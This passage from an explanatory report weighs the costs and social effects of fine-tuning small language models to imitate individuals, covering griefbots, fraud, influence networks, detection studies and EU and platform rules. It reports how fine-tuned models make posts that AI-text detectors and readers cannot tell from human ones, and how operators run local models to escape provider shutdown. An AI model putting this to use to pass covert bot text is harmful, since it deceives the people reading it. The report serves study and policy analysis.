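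The result of the comparison depends on that discount. Without it, each reply costs 0.17 cents, or about $10 a month for 200 replies a day. With the samples saved, a reply costs 0.023 cents, but the samples have to stay unchanged at the start of the prompt, as on a home server. If Dana has ten chats a day, with 20 replies each, and pays the full price only for the first reply in each chat, she pays $1.85 a month. At Weights & Biases' list prices, the same use of this model would cost $1.95.

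The shared model costs one person $1.85 a month, compared with $44 to $70 for a serverless card on Runpod. It is still cheaper for a company with 1,000 users, for whom an H100 would cost $2.86 per user a month. The H100 becomes cheaper at about 1,550 users, when it is generating 9.3 million replies a month, more than three quarters of what it can handle without falling behind at peak times. If each user gets only 20 replies a day, the H100 doesn't become cheaper until the company has about 15,500 users.

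Adding 2,500 tokens of retrieved passages to each prompt raises the shared model's cost to about $6.40 per user, because the passages differ each time and get no discount. One H100 can serve about 600 users with prompts this long, and it is cheaper than the shared model above about 450. Beyond 600, the company needs a second card, which makes the shared model cheaper again up to about 900 users. With 1,000 users, the two H100s cost $5.72 per user, slightly less than the shared model.

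A per-token service that accepts adapters would cost less than either, if it supports the base model and allows enough adapters. Cloudflare allows only 100 adapters per account, which is too few for 1,000 users.

These comparisons are fair only if friends would find the two kinds of reply equally convincing, but fine-tuning mostly did better on style in the tests described earlier. A clear improvement is worth a dollar or two per user, so a company should run the blind comparison before it chooses by cost. It is still reasonable for a new service to start with the shared model, which costs nothing when nobody is texting, and train adapters once it has enough users to fill most of a card.

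## Who can now deploy tuned models to many people

At current prices, one person with about $3,000 a month could give 1,000 people a tuned model each. The low price helps charities, small firms and fraudsters. But many of them could already get what they wanted by prompting a commercial model, and most of what they still lack is not computing power.

### Cheaper answers from dearer hardware

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye, who work with the research group Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The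 decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Graphics cards became much more expensive over the same period. Both trends are possible because

cost per answer = operations per answer × price per operation.

Runpod's rate for the fastest H100 rose 47% between July and November 2026. If a newer model needs a tenth of the operations to give an equally good answer, the answer still costs only about a seventh as much as before (0.1 × 1.47 = 0.147). Developers have reduced the number of operations by training small models to do what only large ones could do before and by using designs such as mixture of experts.

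Prices also depend on competition and on how large a loss a company will accept, so they don't measure efficiency alone. *The Price of Progress* tried to isolate efficiency by looking only at open-weight models and adjusting for falling hardware prices. It found that efficiency improved about threefold a year.

The cost of personal fine-tuning has changed little. Alex paid $2 for a LoRA run in June 2024, and a comparable run on a rented RTX 4090 now costs about $2.60, because an 8B model still needs as many operations per token. The models available to start from have improved. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less. That estimate is based mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the models may not have improved as much at imitating a friend's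 texts.

Training a small model from scratch has also become much cheaper. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2B model on 1.4 trillion tokens for less than $6,900, using up to 96 RTX 5090s. They saved money by doing most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, putting the best training data last and averaging several saved versions of the model. Its scores approach those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. The team estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost over $1.5 million, and that repeating the work behind SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model, would cost $719,000.

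Another group would pay more than $6,900, though. Luo and colleagues counted 22,514 GPU-hours at $0.31 each, which they calculated by spreading the cost of their own machines and electricity over five years. At the median rental price of $0.72, the same hours would cost about $16,200, and at Runpod's $1.39 they would cost $31,300. The $6,900 also leaves out failed runs, data preparation, trial experiments and salaries. Buying 96 of the cards at the September price would cost about $480,000.

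Almost nobody who wants a personal chatbot needs to do this, because the finished Qwen model is free to download. Puro-2B is more useful to university groups that study how training works, and perhaps to people who want a model whose training data they can inspect.

### Uses that low cost makes possible

The simplest beneficial use is a private assistant. Ian's model drafts emails in his own style and runs on a home server without a graphics card. Each training run costs about a dollar. A commercial service could draft the same emails, but Ian would have to share their contents with the provider.

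Small firms usually want a narrow skill more than a personal voice. Convirza, an American company that analyses recorded sales calls, uses dozens of adapters on one Llama 3 8B model, and each adapter scores a different aspect of a call. Predibase, which hosted them, reported that this cost a tenth as much as using OpenAI's models. Predibase had an interest in that comparison, but the saving is plausible because the adapters share one small model, and Convirza would otherwise have had to send a large model long instructions with every call.

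Speakers of languages that commercial models handle badly may gain more. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. It trained Meta's Llama 2 7B further on Swahili and released the result as UlizaLlama in 2023, so it could answer questions in Swahili with a model it controlled. Teaching a model a language takes far more text than teaching it one person's habits, so this was a bigger job than a five-hour run, though still tiny by the standards of companies that make base models. The health workers who check the answers are also a continuing expense, which cheaper computing doesn't reduce.

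Good text prediction can save physical effort for people who are losing the ability to speak or type. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a Google system in which the user types little more than the first letter of each word and a fine-tuned model uses the conversation so far to guess the full sentence. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, typed with their eyes 29–60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual methods.

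SpeakFaster used a 64B model trained on general conversations, not on the two users' own messages. An adapter trained on someone's old chats might guess their phrases correctly more often, and a small model could run on their eye-tracking device. These are reasonable hopes, but the study did not test them. This would also be one of the few uses that give people a pressing reason to save years of messages while they can still write them easily.

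### Models of the dead

Eugenia Kuyda, a software entrepreneur, built one of the first chatbots trained on personal chat history after a car killed her friend Roman Mazurenko in 2015. She collected more than 8,000 lines of his messages from friends and family and trained a small neural network on them. Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the chatbot and felt she was learning things about her son. Several of his friends found the idea disturbing and refused to use the chatbot.

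There is some evidence that such chatbots can comfort people. In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots while grieving. Most found the experience helpful, for instance because they could say things they had not said before the person died. They knew they were talking to a machine. The study cannot show how others would react, or what happens after several years, because it covered only ten people who had chosen to use a chatbot and agreed to discuss it.

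In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) use invented cases to set out the main objections to chatbots that imitate the dead. In one, a company uses the voice of a woman's dead grandmother to recommend a food delivery service. In another, a dying parent signs a 20-year contract for a chatbot, and the adult children, who never wanted it, cannot stop its messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies restrict these services to adults, make clear that users are talking to an AI, and provide a dignified way to retire a chatbot.

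A company can't put advertising in a model of a dead relative that runs on the family's own computer, but family members can still come into conflict over the model. Whoever holds the adapter decides who may talk to it, and a sister who wants it deleted has no company to complain to. The GDPR does not protect the personal data of the dead, but it does protect the living people whose messages are in the archive.

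Invented facts are a greater problem in a model used after someone's death than in a drafting tool. Dana can correct a draft that gets her weekend plans wrong, but if her son asks the model after her death how she met his father, he might get a plausible story in her style and have no way to check it. Retrieving the original messages and showing them next to each reply would help, as would a record of Dana's wishes, made while she is alive.

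### Fraud and automated accounts

The obvious criminal use of a personal model is to impersonate someone and ask their friends for money, but fraudsters already do this without one. In the "Hi Mum" fraud, a stranger pretends to be a parent's child messaging from a new phone number and asks for help with a bill, without knowing how the child writes. Action Fraud, Britain's reporting centre, received 1,235 reports of it between February and June 2022, with losses of over £1.5 million, or about £1,200 per report.

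The best tuned models in the Princeton trial passed as the person in 44% of chats, so a convincing imitation might fool more careful victims or sustain a longer conversation. The danger is greatest for people whose writing is public and whose contacts don't know them well. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials with text messages and AI-generated voices. The warning did not identify the models used, which is typical of such cases. Investigators can't reliably tell from a text message whether the model that wrote it was tuned or prompted.

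Networks of automated accounts leave more evidence. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported on CopyCop, a Russian influence network with more than 300 websites that pose as news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers. CopyCop had earlier used OpenAI's models, but by 2025 it was running altered versions of Llama 3 on its own machines, so no AI company could close its account. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

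In the clearest test of tuned accounts on unsuspecting people, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post in r/ChangeMyView between late 2024 and early 2025 without telling its members or moderators. Members of this Reddit forum award a mark to replies that change their minds. Replies from models with general instructions earned marks 17% of the time, and those from models also given a guess at the other person's age, sex and politics earned them 18% of the time. Replies from a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had earned marks did so 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for human members.

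Fine-tuning therefore made the accounts less persuasive than plain prompting, at least in that forum. The researchers withheld formal publication after protests over the lack of consent, so the figures come from a short draft. The comparison with human members' replies may also be unfair, because the researchers could choose which discussions to enter.

### How fine-tuning affects detection

Fine-tuning has a much clearer effect on whether people notice that a machine wrote a post. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Llama models of 8B and 1B to create 505,159 posts on eleven disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. For comparison, they took 11,000 real posts from Twitter (now X) from before March 2022, so that few if any would be AI-written.

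They tuned each model on either 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019, for five epochs. The Llama models used QLoRA with rank 64 on rented Google machines. Each run took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26. GPT-4o then summarised the topic and opinion of each real post in a sentence or two, and every model wrote a new post from that summary without seeing the original.

The table shows how often two detectors correctly classified posts as human or AI. Half the posts were human, so guessing would give 50%. The first detector was trained on output from the same model it was tested on. The second, GPTZero, is a commercial product. The tuned models were trained on 2,000 tweets.

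| Model | Practised detector, before tuning | Practised detector, after tuning | GPTZero, before tuning | GPTZero, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

GPTZero did no better than chance at detecting text from any tuned model. The 250 readers recruited for the study did little better. They were right 53.9% of the time about posts from the tuned GPT-4o, compared with 61.2% for posts from the ordinary version.

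Most detectors look for signs of untuned models, which write longer posts than people do, use far more emojis and choose more predictable words. After GPT-4o was trained on real tweets, its posts hardly differed from human ones in length or emoji use. It had learned to copy the style of its training data, just as Dana's model learned to write "soz". The training was not designed to evade detection.

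A detector needs examples from the exact model whose output it is meant to detect, and people who run fake accounts have no reason to supply them. When Dawkins and colleagues tested a detector on posts from a tuned 1B model, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2% if it had been trained on posts from a model that differed only in the number of training tweets. Detectors trained on output from the untuned models scored 50–56% on tuned ones.

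Even the best of these detectors would be of little use for judging single posts. Suppose a site has a million posts, 1% of them from a tuned GPT-4o, and the 71.6% detector is equally accurate on AI and human posts. It would flag about 7,200 AI posts and 281,000 human ones, so fewer than 3% of the flagged posts would be AI-written. Judging a whole account works better. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts from one account would be right about 99% of the time. This applies only to the practised detector, because more posts don't help a detector that is no better than chance.

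The study covers short English posts from one site and tests only what can be detected from the text. Platforms can also see when an account was created, how often it posts, which IP address it connects from and which other accounts it acts with. Fine-tuning a model doesn't remove these signs, and platforms used them to catch automated accounts long before language models could write well.

### What stays scarce

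Generating a million posts of 40 tokens, each from a 100-token prompt, would cost $3.60 at DeepInfra's lowest rates. An influence campaign takes more than text, though, so the price of computing was not the main barrier to running one. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which paid people to write its posts, had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million in September 2016, according to a US indictment. Language models, with or without tuning, have replaced much of the labour of writing such posts.

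Fake accounts cost far more than the text they post. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in 2025, tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by SMS. The average price was 26 cents with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. If each account made 100 posts before the platform removed it, a million posts would require 10,000 accounts. Verifying them with American numbers would cost $2,600, about 700 times as much as the text. WhatsApp closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, so criminals can obtain accounts in large numbers, but they have to keep buying them.

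An audience is harder to get. In a report on five influence operations it had stopped by May 2024, OpenAI found that none had meaningfully increased its audience by using OpenAI's models. The Zurich accounts avoided this problem by replying in a forum with millions of members. But replies reach only the people in that discussion, and a popular forum has moderators who know its members' habits.

The scarcest material for imitating a particular person is their messages. A useful model needs at least 500 of the person's replies, and preferably a few thousand. Dana has all of hers, but each friend has only some of them. A thief who copies her phone gets them all, but can probably also open her messaging apps and write from her real account, which is more convincing than any imitation from a new number. Politicians, journalists and others with years of public posts are much less protected by this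 scarcity.

An honest service also needs a lot of its users' time. If a company has 1,000 users, each of them has to export a chat archive, clean it, and ask permission from the friends who wrote half of it. This could easily take 20 hours per person, or 20,000 hours in total, while training the adapters costs $2,600. The company then has to retrain the models, answer complaints and move to a new base model every year or two.

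Memory chips limit everybody, because the price of a new server depends on what memory costs. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers have raised prices months after customers signed contracts, and *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a further increase will take effect early in 2027. Rents may not rise with prices, because the owner of an existing server has to accept whatever customers will pay. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply in the autumn. If demand keeps weakening, hosting could become cheaper while buying a card stays expensive.

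### Could a prompt have done the same?

Commercial models already offered most of this before small tuned models became practical. In 2020, Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used a website called Project December to talk to an imitation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He gave the site a short description and a few lines of her writing, which it passed to GPT-3 as a prompt without training a model.

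Fraud shows the same pattern. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. For one group, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of them fine-tuned, searched for public information about each person and wrote the emails. In that group, 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts and 12% of those sent ordinary junk mail. In 2025, WhatsApp and OpenAI broke up a scam centre in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to write its first messages to victims.

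Even the detection results partly support this view. The text that was hardest to detect came from versions of GPT-4o, a commercial model, tuned through a service that OpenAI is now closing. Prompting without any training also made text harder to detect. When Dawkins and colleagues gave the ordinary GPT-4o a real post and asked for ten variations on it, GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 62.3%.

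Fine-tuning brought it the rest of the way to chance and doesn't require a real post for every batch. It also matched personal style better in most of the tests described earlier. These advantages are real, but they are smaller than the advantage of having a language model at all.

The larger change is that nobody can withdraw an 8B model once it is on a user's laptop, so a grieving family can keep its chatbot and CopyCop can keep its writing tool. OpenAI can cut off people who use its hosted models, including fraudsters. In 2021, it ended the Project December developer's access to GPT-3 after he refused its request to add monitoring and restrictions. Nobody could withdraw the first open-weight models either, and the falling price has mainly increased the number of people who can take advantage of that.

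### Rules for people who tune models

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties such as documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who tunes such a model could in principle become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this depends on how much computation the tuning uses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that training the original took.

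Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of it is 2.4 × 10²³. The LoRA run on 13,000 replies takes 8.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, about a millionth of the original training. It would have to be 300,000 times as large to reach the threshold, and would then cost about $660,000 on rented H100s. A company that trains 1,000 such adapters is still 300 times below the threshold, even if it has to add them all together.

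If the maker of a model doesn't disclose how much computation was used to train it, and the person tuning it can't estimate the figure, the limit for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The worked run still uses less than 1/40,000 of that amount. Anyone who exceeded the limit would have to document only the modification and the new training data, not the whole model.

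These duties may not apply to Puro-2B, even though its makers trained it from scratch. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Training a 2B model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²², a sixth of that. The threshold is not absolute, because the Commission also considers how wide a range of tasks a model can do. The guidelines are not binding law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

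Other duties apply to the chatbot as a product, regardless of how much computation the tuning took. Article 50 of the Act requires a company that offers a chatbot to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes, so it does not require Dana to tell Tom that a model drafted her message. Data-protection and fraud laws apply separately. In California, a law passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

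Model licences also apply to individuals. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 require anyone who distributes a tuned version to start its name with "Llama". They also prohibit impersonating someone without consent or legal right, creating fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human. Because of the last prohibition, even someone who imitates only themselves should label the chatbot as AI. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen4-35B-A3B and Gemma 4, has no such restrictions on use. Meta can end a licence and go to court, but it has no practical way to discover what a private adapter generates.

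Messaging platforms can see more and act faster, and their rules on bots differ. Telegram welcomes bots but labels them, and a bot can't message someone who hasn't contacted it first. Paying users can also let a bot reply for them. Discord bans automating ordinary user accounts and requires people to register a separate bot. WhatsApp bans unauthorised automation and bulk messaging on personal accounts. In January 2026, it also barred companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through its business service, a rule that European competition authorities have challenged.

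Dana's safest choice on any of these platforms is a registered bot under a name such as "Dana's bot", or a private tool that drafts messages and leaves her to send them. If she connects the model directly to her personal account, she could lose the account and the chat history she would need to train the next version.
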